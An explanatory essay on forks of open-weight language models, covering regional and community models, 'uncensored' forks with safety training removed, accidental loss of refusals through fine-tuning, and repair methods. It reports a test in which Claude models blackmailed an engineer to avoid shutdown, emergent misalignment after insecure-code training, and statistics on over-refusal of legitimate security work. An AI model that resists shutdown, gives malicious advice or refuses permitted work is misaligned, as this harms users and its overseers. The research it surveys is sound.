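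Leslie Teo, who leads AI product work at AI Singapore, told Computer Weekly that the aim is AI that can "truly understand the languages, cultures and communities of this region". AI Singapore's tests measure only part of this. The documentation for the newest edition, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, lists tests of translation, summarization, reasoning, instruction-following and similar tasks, and one test of cultural knowledge. A model might know what a Thai family serves at a funeral and still give advice about grief that the family finds cold. To score conversations, AI Singapore had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compare SEA-LION's answers with its own. AI Singapore also warns that it has not aligned this edition for safety.

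SEA-LION has derivative models and potential users. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* reports more than 14,000 downloads of version 3 and names Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian model built on it. It also cites 38 million monthly users of the payment app GoPay who have access to an AI assistant named Dira, though this figure does not measure how many of them use Dira.

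### Latam-GPT and the price of local knowledge

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, CENIA, launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 to counter the bias of an industry centered on the United States, as AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026) reported. More than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists in eight countries supported the work, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026). The project also aimed to make the region less dependent on American and Chinese technology.

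Latam-GPT is a fork of an American model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developers continued Llama's training on about 230 billion words of Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous-language text that they had permission to use. *LatamGPT* (Florez, 2026) estimates that one pass through this text cost about $360,000 in computing. A consortium of universities can afford that, but it is far more than most churches or neighborhood groups could pay.

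CENIA published Latam-GPT's weights in June 2026 without any test results. *Local Knowledge at a Price* (Araujo, 2026) therefore compared the model with the Llama model it came from and with two newer open models less than half its size. The comparison included CHOCLO, a test of 104,847 questions about Latin American food, wildlife, geography, traditions and public figures.

| Test (score out of 100) | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
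|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Academic reasoning in Spanish | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School math in Spanish | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| Emotional reasoning in Spanish | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |

Latam-GPT gained 1.9 points in local knowledge and lost 15.7 in academic reasoning. The gain is uncertain because CENIA made the culture test itself and a single AI model graded the answers. In a related post, *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, Araujo describes such early results as a preview until the developers publish their own.

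Araujo argues that CENIA's collection of regional texts may be more valuable than the model. Any developer could train on the texts or let a model look things up in them, and they won't go out of date as quickly as a fork of a 2024 model. This seems right for factual knowledge. But a community that uses its texts through someone else's model still depends on that model's owner, and Latam-GPT's backers wanted to escape that dependence.

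Large general models already know a good deal about Latin America. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested several models on questions about Latin American culture. PatagonIA, a model specialized in Chilean Spanish, did no better than medium-sized general models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 81.5 percent of the questions from Spanish-speaking Latin America and 88 percent of the questions about Spain, so some of the imbalance that motivated Latam-GPT is real.

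None of these tests shows whether Latam-GPT is less biased toward the United States than Llama. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* argues that fine-tuning inherits the original model's cultural biases. The R1 forks suggest that retuning can reverse specific political judgments if developers target them. Broader habits, such as assumptions about family or work, may be harder to notice and therefore harder to change. Latam-GPT's developers mainly added regional text, which may teach a model how Peruvians celebrate a holiday without changing the advice it gives them.

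### Political models as parts of a larger system

Hartford wanted separate models for Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. Feng and colleagues came close to building the political ones in *Modular Pluralism* (2024). They fine-tuned six copies of a small Mistral model on news articles and social media posts with left-wing, centrist or right-wing leanings. A larger main model uses these "community models" in three ways.

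To present a range of views, the main model asks all six for comments and summarizes them. To answer from one viewpoint, it picks the comment that best fits that viewpoint and bases its answer on it. To match a population's spread of opinion, it produces a separate set of answer probabilities after reading each comment, and then averages them:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆,

where dᵢ is the set of probabilities after reading community model i's comment, and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. Suppose there were only two communities, with 40 and 60 percent of the population. If the main model supports a tax with probability 0.9 after reading the first comment and 0.2 after reading the second, the combined probability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

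This design answers the objection that separate models would leave each community hearing mainly its own opinion. It also lets researchers add a model for a neglected group without retraining the main one.

Feng and colleagues tested the system on American survey questions by asking it to answer as a member of a particular group. ChatGPT picked the group's most common answer 53.1 percent of the time on its own and 56.4 percent with the community models. The improvement was larger for supporters of a political party, from 45.7 to 54 percent, as one would expect since the community models were trained on political writing. Simply telling ChatGPT to reflect diverse values lowered its overall score to 48.9 percent.

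But the researchers chose the texts, and left-wing journalists may not think like left-wing voters. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, says it is a strong assumption, and difficult to test, that each community model represents its community. Jo instead fine-tuned a small Llama model directly on people's survey answers. On questions the model had not seen, the average gap between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. But a similar model that Jo tuned on game show answers lost its ability to write creatively. A community that retunes a model to its opinions might also damage abilities it doesn't think to test.

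Researchers have kept using the system. For example, *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) compares a new medical method with it. This research use is quite different from Republicans or Democrats choosing such a model for their own questions.

### What labels reveal about 1.86 million models

A few prominent cases can't show what most forks are like. Laufer and colleagues studied the whole of Hugging Face by comparing the labels on each model's page, which record its languages, license, task, software and so on. They turned each set of labels into a list of numbers, one for each term, and gave rare terms more weight than common ones. The similarity of two models i and j is then

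similarity = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖),

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the two lists. The score is 1 if the labels match exactly and 0 if they have no terms in common.

For example, suppose an original model has the labels "English", "French", "Chinese" and "text generation". Two forks each have "English", "text generation" and the name of the same training program. If every label has equal weight, the forks' similarity to each other is 1. Each fork shares two labels with the original, so its similarity to the original is 2 / (√4 × √3), or about 0.58.

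Laufer and colleagues found that models on Hugging Face fine-tuned from the same original resembled one another more, on average, than they resembled the original. If forkers changed labels at random, each fork should be closer to the original than to the other forks, so the forks must be changing in similar directions. The result held whether the comparison used labels or written descriptions, and for all three ways of scoring similarity.

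Large original models tend to list many languages, while their forks tend to list one or a few, most often English. Of the models that list any language, more than 75 percent include English and 4.4 percent include Chinese, the second most common. Laufer and colleagues found no comparable drift toward Chinese, even though Chinese companies are publishing more and more models. SEA-LION and Latam-GPT are exceptions to the trend toward English.

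The description of an original model is on average about twice as long as that of a model derived from it, and about 30 percent of derived models' descriptions contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Licenses also change, often to looser terms.

These results are much weaker evidence about values than the comparison with family resemblance might suggest. A Catholic fork and an atheist fork would look almost identical if both listed English and text generation. A fork's developer may list only English because the training examples were in English, even though the fork can still write good French. Some of the similarity between forks may also come from fine-tuning programs that automatically fill in the same labels and descriptions. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that changes in what Hugging Face asks developers to report can also affect the comparison.

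The averages could also obscure a small minority of models with new values. If only one model in a thousand had them, Hugging Face would still hold about 1,860 such models, and they would barely affect the overall trend.

### How well general models fit communities

Whether the shortage of community forks matters depends partly on how well general models already serve communities. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 general models on 12,149 tasks from 6,919 Reddit communities. In the main task, a model reads a description of a community and a post from it, then tries to pick the reply that members liked best from about four options. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3 percent of the time and the worst 29.6 percent, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing.

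The models did worse on communities with fewer subscribers. This supports the case for forking, because small communities have the least influence over a developer. But they also produce the least text for training a fork.

Reddit votes are a rough guide to a community's values, since people also reward jokes and early replies. Even a longtime member might often guess the votes wrong. A group of hobbyists differs from a religion or a nation, and the tested models, such as GPT-4o and Grok 4, are now well behind the best models. The low scores therefore don't prove that today's models misunderstand most communities.

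All the models that Lin and Wei compared in this way predicted a community's preferences better when they were given its actual conversations instead of a summary. A community might therefore get some of the benefit of a fork by giving a general model more of the community's own writing.

Lin and Wei also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the preferences of many communities. It predicted individuals' answers to a separate social survey better than a model that only received instructions, which favors retuning over steering. But they trained one model for many communities, so the result doesn't show that each community needs its own model.

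### Testing whether forks differ in values

The R1 forks show that retuning can reverse a model's politics, and the regional models show that public institutions will pay to adapt models to neglected languages. These are different kinds of variety. The evidence of convergence covers far more models than these examples, but it consists of labels. Most forks may be interchangeable work tools, while a small number embody real disagreements. Forks may also be speaking more languages while their judgments grow more alike, as SEA-LION's imitation of Qwen suggests.

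To find out, researchers would need to put the same questions to an original model, its forks and a representative sample of each community. They could then measure how far each model's answers are from the community's, for instance with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If d is that distance, the fork's benefit to community g is

benefit = d(original, g) − d(fork, g).

A positive result means the fork is closer to the community than the original is. Suppose the original's distance is 0.50 and the fork's is 0.40, a benefit of 0.10. If the original's distance falls to 0.38 when a user describes the community to it, this steering represents the community slightly better than the fork does. Comparing the forks' answers with one another would show whether they are converging.

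Surveys are a narrow test, so community members would also have to judge longer conversations, and researchers would have to report disagreements among them. The compressed copy of R1 1776 shows why researchers should test the versions people run as well as the original upload.

None of the studies of SEA-LION, Latam-GPT or the R1 forks described here makes this full comparison. Even choosing which forks to test would be hard, because Hugging Face's labels don't show whose values a fork's makers wanted it to reflect or who chose its training examples.

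## Model forks with the safety training removed

Forks without safeguards are easier to find than forks with distinct values, because their makers usually put "uncensored" or a similar word in the name. Researchers who searched Hugging Face for such clues found thousands of these forks, which make up less than 1 percent of the models on the site. The forks they tested complied with most dangerous requests.

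### How many there are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the most recent count of stripped forks. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 labeled about 30 percent as false matches. It classified 3,471 as original stripped forks and 8,164 as compressed copies, about 2.4 copies for each original.

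At least 1,055 accounts published originals. Of these, 61 percent published only one, and only 24 percent also published copies. Three accounts published 52 percent of all the copies, and some redistributors convert models on request. Popular originals are copied far more than the average original. For example, other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine each.

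Before November 2025, people published about 89 originals a month. New software then automated the removal of safeguards, and over the next four and a half months the average rose to about 338. More than 40 percent of all the originals in the count date from that period. The software accounted for just over half of the new originals in early 2026. The others came to roughly 150 a month, well above the earlier average, so automation was not the only cause of the increase.

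These figures are approximate. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand, and 10a Labs didn't measure how many stripped forks its search missed. The count covers only Hugging Face, so it leaves out private copies and other model libraries. It also counts pages rather than distinct sets of weights, so the same model can appear several times.

Two earlier studies found similar totals. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 model pages by September 2025, using search terms such as "roleplay" and "unlock" that can also describe models with their safeguards intact. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced each model's source models and training data and identified 11,598 "uncensored" models, about three quarters of them compressed copies.

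But Lin and colleagues' total includes models that never had safeguards to remove. The most downloaded, at almost 20 million, is a company's original model, which had no safety training. The second most liked is R1 1776, which Perplexity retuned to discuss topics that China censors. "Uncensored" can therefore describe a fork retuned to different values as well as one with its safety training removed.

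### Why a share below 1 percent reveals little

Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in 2025. For the originals that 10a Labs found, the share is

3,471 / 1,860,000 ≈ 0.19%.

With the compressed copies included, the share is 11,635 out of 1,860,000, or about 0.63 percent. The same calculation gives 0.46 percent for the count by Sokhansanj and 0.62 percent for the count by Lin and colleagues.

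The 0.63 percent share combines figures from different dates, because 10a Labs kept counting until March 2026 and Hugging Face had grown by then. Using theCUBE Research's January 2026 figure of 2.43 million for the site's total would lower the share to 0.48 percent.

A bigger problem is that the 1.86 million models include ones that label images or transcribe speech, which have no refusals to remove. A fairer comparison would use only models that hold conversations. If those made up a tenth of the total, for instance, stripped forks and their copies would be about 6 percent of the conversational models.

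Duplicates also distort the calculation. The 0.19 percent figure counts only original forks but divides by a total that includes many copies of ordinary models, so it is probably too low. The 0.63 percent figure includes copies in both the fork count and the total, so a fork that ten people have compressed counts eleven times.

Downloads are another possible indicator of how much these models are used. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the 8,608 models, not many more than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face through August 2025. Dividing Sokhansanj's total by that figure gives a share of about 2 percent, roughly four times the share based on Sokhansanj's count of pages.

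Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. A rented server may download the same model every time it starts, while a single download can supply an application with thousands of users. Hugging Face had no download figures for 837 of the models in Sokhansanj's study. Downloads are also very uneven, with five accounts receiving 60.6 percent of those recorded. About half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each, according to Hugging Face (2026), so many stripped forks probably have hardly any users.

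It isn't clear how much people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj attributes only 10.1 percent of the downloads to compressed models, yet one account that specializes in compressing models received 21.5 percent of the downloads. Many compressed models probably weren't labeled as compressed.

These numbers don't measure harm. In 10a Labs' count, 41 percent of the models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on many laptops. A thousand forks of models this small may be less dangerous than one fork of a leading model that can find and exploit security flaws.

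### How stripped forks answer dangerous requests

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent on average and the unmodified models with 19.2 percent. The gap was wider among requests for directly harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people. The unmodified models complied with almost none of these requests and the modified models with more than 75 percent. Small models sometimes complied as often as far larger ones.

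An AI model graded the answers. In a sample of 300, its judgments of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own 99.7 percent of the time. Only about 3 percent of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, so losing their safeguards hadn't obviously broken them. But the grading counted partial compliance and didn't test whether the instructions would work, so a confident answer with a serious mistake still counted as compliance.

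The averages also combine different kinds of refusal. Some of the 50 requests threaten a government's reputation more than anyone's safety, such as those for a poem praising Tibetan independence and a post questioning the Chinese Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. A value-retuned fork might answer both and still refuse to help with fraud. The results for harmful instructions are therefore better evidence of lost safeguards than the overall average.

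Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with 55 requests. The 84 "uncensored" models answered 69 percent of them without refusing, compared with 23 percent for 22 ordinary models. The researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they would have missed any that were worded unusually. Two AI graders also scored the answers from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The "uncensored" models averaged more than 4 and the ordinary ones less than 2.

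*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by the London nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, reports a test limited to terrorism and violent extremism. The group put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models. Two of these were forks with the safety training removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests they received. Two forks are too few to represent thousands, but the result is consistent with those of the larger tests.

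Ordinary models did badly too. Across all 27 models, about a third of the answers gave an attacker useful help beyond what a web search easily finds. Even if every answer from the two stripped forks was useful to an attacker, the other 25 models must have given such help more than a quarter of the time, assuming each model received a similar number of requests. The nonprofit considers its results a minimum because it asked each question only once and only in English, and covered only 26 of the 151 types of misuse on its list.

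When the same requests were framed as research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent. Someone willing to lie about their purpose can therefore get a good deal of help from a model that still has its safeguards, which reduces the marginal risk of a fork without them. The reduction is smaller for explosives, because the models refused about 80 percent of those requests.

### What people build with them

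10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications that run on a stripped fork or recommend one, and found 1,643. The most common were general chatbots (37 percent), followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs (16 percent each). An AI classifier labeled 411 of the applications (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. It labeled the rest as ambiguous because they could serve good or bad ends.

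The classifier put no application in a harmless category, although a program that summarizes documents would seem to belong there. By contrast, two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues examined 229 applications on GitHub and judged most of them benign and 14, or about 6 percent, malicious. Eleven of the 14 offered role-play, including one that imitated Hitler and produced hateful text, and three offered explicit stories. The two studies used different searches and definitions, so the share of malicious applications remains very uncertain.

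New applications that use stripped forks became more common before the removal of safeguards was automated. People published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, with the sharpest growth beginning in mid-2025. 10a Labs thinks this happened because compressed models had become much easier to install. If so, the use of stripped forks depends more on how easy they are to install than on how many exist.

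Lin and colleagues also identified 52 commercial websites that use "uncensored" models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 unrestricted chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and eight erotic stories; some offered more than one service. The researchers count explicit role-play and storytelling as cybercrime, which is too broad a label for fiction that adults write for themselves. But one role-play service with more than 14,000 active users reportedly hosted prompts associated with child sexual abuse. The service has begun to remove them, though some users have found ways around its rules.

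The researchers found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. Most advertised applications, and in the others experienced users taught newcomers to run models themselves. The listings are direct evidence that criminals are interested in these models, but they don't show how many crimes the models made possible.

There is little evidence from actual attacks because nobody can watch what people do with a model on their own computer. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR, describes a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives, but such claims are hard to check. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism, extremism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. That count covers AI tools in general,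 so it doesn't show how many attackers used forks with the safety training removed.

Refusals can also protect the person asking. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research center, told NPR that he worries less about the information modified models provide than about the encouragement they give. He described modified models that cheerfully praised a plan to build a bomb, and feared their effect on someone who had no one else to talk to. Tests that record only whether a model complied would not detect this danger.

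### Reasons for wanting fewer refusals

Many people have reasons unrelated to crime for wanting models that refuse less. Hartford gave the example of a novelist whose villains torture and murder. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models whose descriptions mentioned explicit role-play and 2,369 whose descriptions mentioned explicit storytelling, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Some models are counted in more than one of these figures.

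This is good evidence that people want explicit entertainment, but weak evidence that ordinary models obstruct serious writers. A writer whose plot includes a poisoner needs a convincing scene but seldom a working recipe. A fork for adult fiction could therefore drop its refusals about sex and violence between fictional adults and keep those that prevent serious harm, which would make it a value-retuned fork.

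The evidence is better for security work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, but three models from 2024 refused or answered evasively 12.2 percent of the time. That rate rose to 43.8 percent for requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3 percent for requests to analyze malicious software. The models never refused to help read activity logs, where the language sounds less like an attack.

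Telling the models that the work was authorized seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned permission and 11.6 percent of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of permission from the first set, refusals fell to 13.7 percent. They suggest that the models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

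These results support improving safeguards more than removing them. The open-weight model in the study refused 6.6 percent of the requests, compared with 19.5 percent for the most cautious closed model. A defender could have used the open model for more than nine requests in ten, without needing a fork with its safety training removed. The remaining refusals could still matter during an attack, when a defender has no time to rephrase a question, or when an AI agent is working alone and might not try again.

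Other users are tired of models that refuse harmless questions, a fault called over-refusal. Developers have reduced it, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six current models get nearly perfect scores on the older tests for it. The problem hasn't disappeared, though. Developers may have tuned their models to those well-known tests, and the small open models that people most often remove safety training from may do worse.

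Over-refusal can also be reduced without removing every safeguard. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes experiments that change the examples of refusal in safety training so that models make fewer false refusals, with almost no effect on their general abilities. Production of stripped models rose almost fourfold once removing safeguards became easy. If over-refusal were the main reason for stripping models, one might expect production to have slowed as newer models improved.

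Some professionals need a model that will imitate a criminal. Hunter told NPR that police may use modified models to simulate possible terrorist attacks, and the head of an AI security company said that such models can help catch offenders and support security research. These uses are plausible, but the evidence for them is expert opinion rather than measurement. These organizations could also get such a model from a developer that verifies who they are and doesn't release it publicly.

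The programmer behind one tool for removing safeguards defended it to NPR on political grounds. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and fears that existing power structures will become permanent if only powerful people have unrestricted models. Private access for police and security companies would make that worry more serious. But his argument would be stronger if the tool removed only refusals about opinions and political information, because a model's willingness to help strangers commit fraud gives citizens little power over a government.

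### Why deleting an original leaves its copies

When someone compresses a stripped fork and republishes it, the new page holds a complete, working model, so deleting the original page doesn't affect the copy. Anyone who has downloaded either version can also publish it again.

Lin and colleagues also found 3,826 of their 11,598 models, or 33 percent, on at least one of five platforms other than Hugging Face. Some of these platforms copy models from Hugging Face to attract users. Removing a model from one platform therefore doesn't remove it from the others.

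Suppose a fork exists as one original and two copies under different accounts, and a site has a 90 percent chance of finding and deleting each. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one version survives is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

With nine copies and the original, it rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The chances aren't independent, since a site that closes a large redistributor's account removes many copies at once. The three largest accounts held 52 percent of the copies 10a Labs counted, so closing them would remove far more than deleting a few originals would.

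One of those three accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. It had published 936 compressed models, and 10a Labs reports that copies remain elsewhere. Other redistributors can compress the same originals again. Even if every version of a stripped fork disappeared, the ordinary model it came from would usually still be available, and someone could remove its safety training again with software that now automates most of the process.

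Copying protects value-retuned forks in the same way. A community that relies on a fork in its own language can keep using it if the maker loses interest or a government orders the original page closed. If Perplexity withdrew R1 1776, the compressed copies published by others would still be available.

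## Whether values can be changed without losing safeguards

Some people deliberately remove a model's refusals, but a community that retunes a model for its own language or manners may lose them without noticing, because values and safeguards are stored in the same weights. Microsoft avoided this when it retuned R1, but it had a large set of safety examples to train on. A church or a language institute may have only its own texts and conversations.

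### How harmless training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that models can lose safeguards by accident. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular collections of harmless examples that people use to make models more helpful. They tested the models with 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer for harm from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on the harmless examples made both models less safe. Deliberately harmful examples did more damage, and a small number of them removed most of the safety training.

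The arithmetic of fine-tuning helps explain the accidental losses. Training adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

−log p(a₁ | u₁) − log p(a₂ | u₂) − … − log p(aₘ | uₘ),

where p(aᵢ | uᵢ) is the probability that the model gives the example answer aᵢ to the request uᵢ. If training raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 for one example, the example's share of the sum falls from 0.69 to 0.11. A collection of conversations about cooking and funerals contains no requests for weapons, so the sum gets no larger if the model starts to answer them.

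Qi and colleagues suggest two ways the refusals might weaken. New training may overwrite the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or the model may learn from hundreds of helpful answers that it should always help. In either case, including some refusals of dangerous requests in the training examples should help preserve the safeguards, because training would then penalize the model if it stopped refusing those requests.

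The forker also has to notice the loss of safeguards. Qi and colleagues imagine developers who build a chatbot for high-school students, trust the original model's safety and take no precautions of their own. The chatbot might teach well and pass every test on school subjects while giving students harmful answers on other topics.

### What happened to published fine-tunes

In those experiments, the researchers ran their own training on models from 2023. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examined small models that other people had already published, including nine versions of Llama-3.2-1B and five of Qwen3-1.7B. The official chat model in each family served as the standard for the others. Excluding those two models and Meta's raw Llama model, from before its chat and safety training, leaves only 11 actual forks.

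Each model answered prompts from 15 public tests and received four scores from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. The scores measured how well it resisted harmful requests, how well it resisted requests for help with cyberattacks, how readily it answered harmless requests, and its general knowledge and reasoning.

The Llama versions scored 50.9 on average for resisting harmful requests, compared with 55.8 for the official chat model. Leaving out the raw model shrinks the average loss from 4.9 points to 3.1. The Qwen forks averaged 64.7, slightly above their original's 64.0, but that average includes a loss of 13.5 points for a programming model and a gain of 18.5 for a model that operates other software. The Qwen forks also became more cautious with harmless requests, and their score for answering them fell from 46.4 to 26.3.

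A fork's purpose did not reliably predict its safety. A Qwen fork trained on harmful data lost only 2.7 points, far less than the programming model, and a Llama fork with deliberately weakened refusals lost 1.9. The original models already did badly on these tests, so their scores had less room to fall than those of a large, cautious model would.

Vikhr-Instruct, a Russian-language model, is the closest model in the sample to a community fork. It scored 6.2 points higher than the official Llama chat model on resisting harmful requests and 11.6 points higher on resisting cyberattack requests, so retuning a model for a language doesn't always weaken its safeguards. But the tests are mainly in English, so they are weak evidence of how the model behaves in Russian.

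All these figures are rough, because three AI models judged the answers by majority vote and all three agreed on only 22.4 percent of them. Han and Takahashi also selected well-documented models, so their averages don't show how often fine-tunes on Hugging Face lose safeguards.

### Repairing a fork

If a fork has lost refusals by accident, its maker could repeat the safety training, but that takes data, money and skill. Han and Takahashi propose a cheaper repair that needs no further training. They calculate a small correction to the weights from the difference between the official chat model's internal activity when it reads harmful requests and its activity when it reads harmless ones. A user can add this correction to any fork of the same original. The calculation takes a minute or two on one graphics processor and doesn't require knowing how the forker trained the model.

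They measure success by how much of the lost score the repair recovers:

recovery = (repaired − fork) / (original − fork).

The repair raised the average Llama score on harmful requests by 8.5 points after a loss of 4.9, so the repaired models resisted these requests better than the official one. Han and Takahashi also tried two earlier methods on the same models. RESTA makes a larger correction to the weights, and SafetyLock adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers.

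| Llama models (average score) | Harmful requests | Cyberattack requests | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official chat model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Other versions, unrepaired | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |

All three methods improved safety, but SafetyLock caused many more needless refusals. None restored the general ability the models had lost. The new method's side effects were worse on a larger model. On four derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the score for resisting harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless ones by 7.6.

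Vikhr-Instruct was one of three Llama forks whose overall average was lower after the repair. Its score for answering harmless requests fell by 4.8 points. When Han and Takahashi recalculated the correction with a different set of harmless examples, that score rose by 1.2 points instead. Whoever chooses those examples therefore influences what the repaired model will discuss.

This correction could be a problem for communities that fork a model to escape its political refusals. It comes from the original model, so it might restore the refusal to discuss a massacre along with the refusal to help with weapons. Compressing a small version of R1 1776 had a similar effect. A community could perhaps keep the correction from doing this by including questions about the massacre among the harmless examples. Han and Takahashi tested safety and ability but not whether the forks kept the values their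 makers had given them.

More thorough repairs may also become affordable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised further training to correct ten faults, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt took about half an hour on one processor. The agents' best methods reduced the faults, largely preserved the models' abilities, and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents worked toward scores on public tests, so a small language community would first need a test, in its own language, of the refusals it wants to keep.

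### Training on different groups' ratings

Communities can also disagree about what a safe answer is. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao et al., 2025) studied what happens when a model learns from one group's judgments instead of everyone's. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to prompts about gender. They used a five-point scale to rate each answer's toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. A model without safety training wrote the answers, so that raters would see plenty of objectionable ones.

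People rating the same answer disagreed roughly 85 percent of the time. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44 percent more than White participants did.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher in models trained on White participants' ratings than in those trained on Black participants'.

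These changes showed up only in the quality being rated. For instance, switching between women's and men's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to change one value without affecting the others, though the researchers could have missed a small effect. A model can also be polite and still explain how to make a poison, and the researchers didn't test whether the models still refused dangerous requests.

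Ali and colleagues also varied the rating scale and the way they combined conflicting ratings. All the versions reduced toxicity, by very different amounts.

| Ratings in the training data | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale without neutral ratings | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
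| Majority rating for each answer | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The researchers conclude that including more views made the models safer. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than following the majority. Part of this may come from having more data, since the unanimous answers were a small fraction of the total. But averaging worked much better than a majority vote, even though both leave one rating per answer. An average preserves some information about how strongly the minority objected, which a majority vote discards.

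The clearest trade-off was between goals. Training for low toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, whereas training for emotional awareness as well reduced it by 0.159. Emotional awareness improved by a similar amount either way. A community that wants its fork to be gentle, devout and safe may likewise get less of each than if it pursued only one, and would have to measure each separately to find out.

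The results depend on whose standard is used. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85 percent of the time, but the men whose ratings produced the "more toxic" models might not have found those models toxic. Agreement about toxicity within each group was also far from complete. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so a model trained on conservatives' ratings would still give answers that many conservatives dislike.

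### How far trained values spread

A fork's training examples cover a tiny part of what people will ask it, so its other answers depend largely on what it infers from those examples. Sometimes it generalizes far too broadly. Bengio and colleagues describe models that developers fine-tuned to write insecure code and that then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment.

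The finding should concern people who retune the values of a fork, as well as programmers. A political movement that trains a model to mislead its opponents might end up with one that also deceives the movement's own members. Training a model in a community's table manners seems much less likely to do this, because nothing in the examples suggests a malicious character.

The effects of training can also spread too little, as Anthropic found when it tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. Its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell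 to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 percent.

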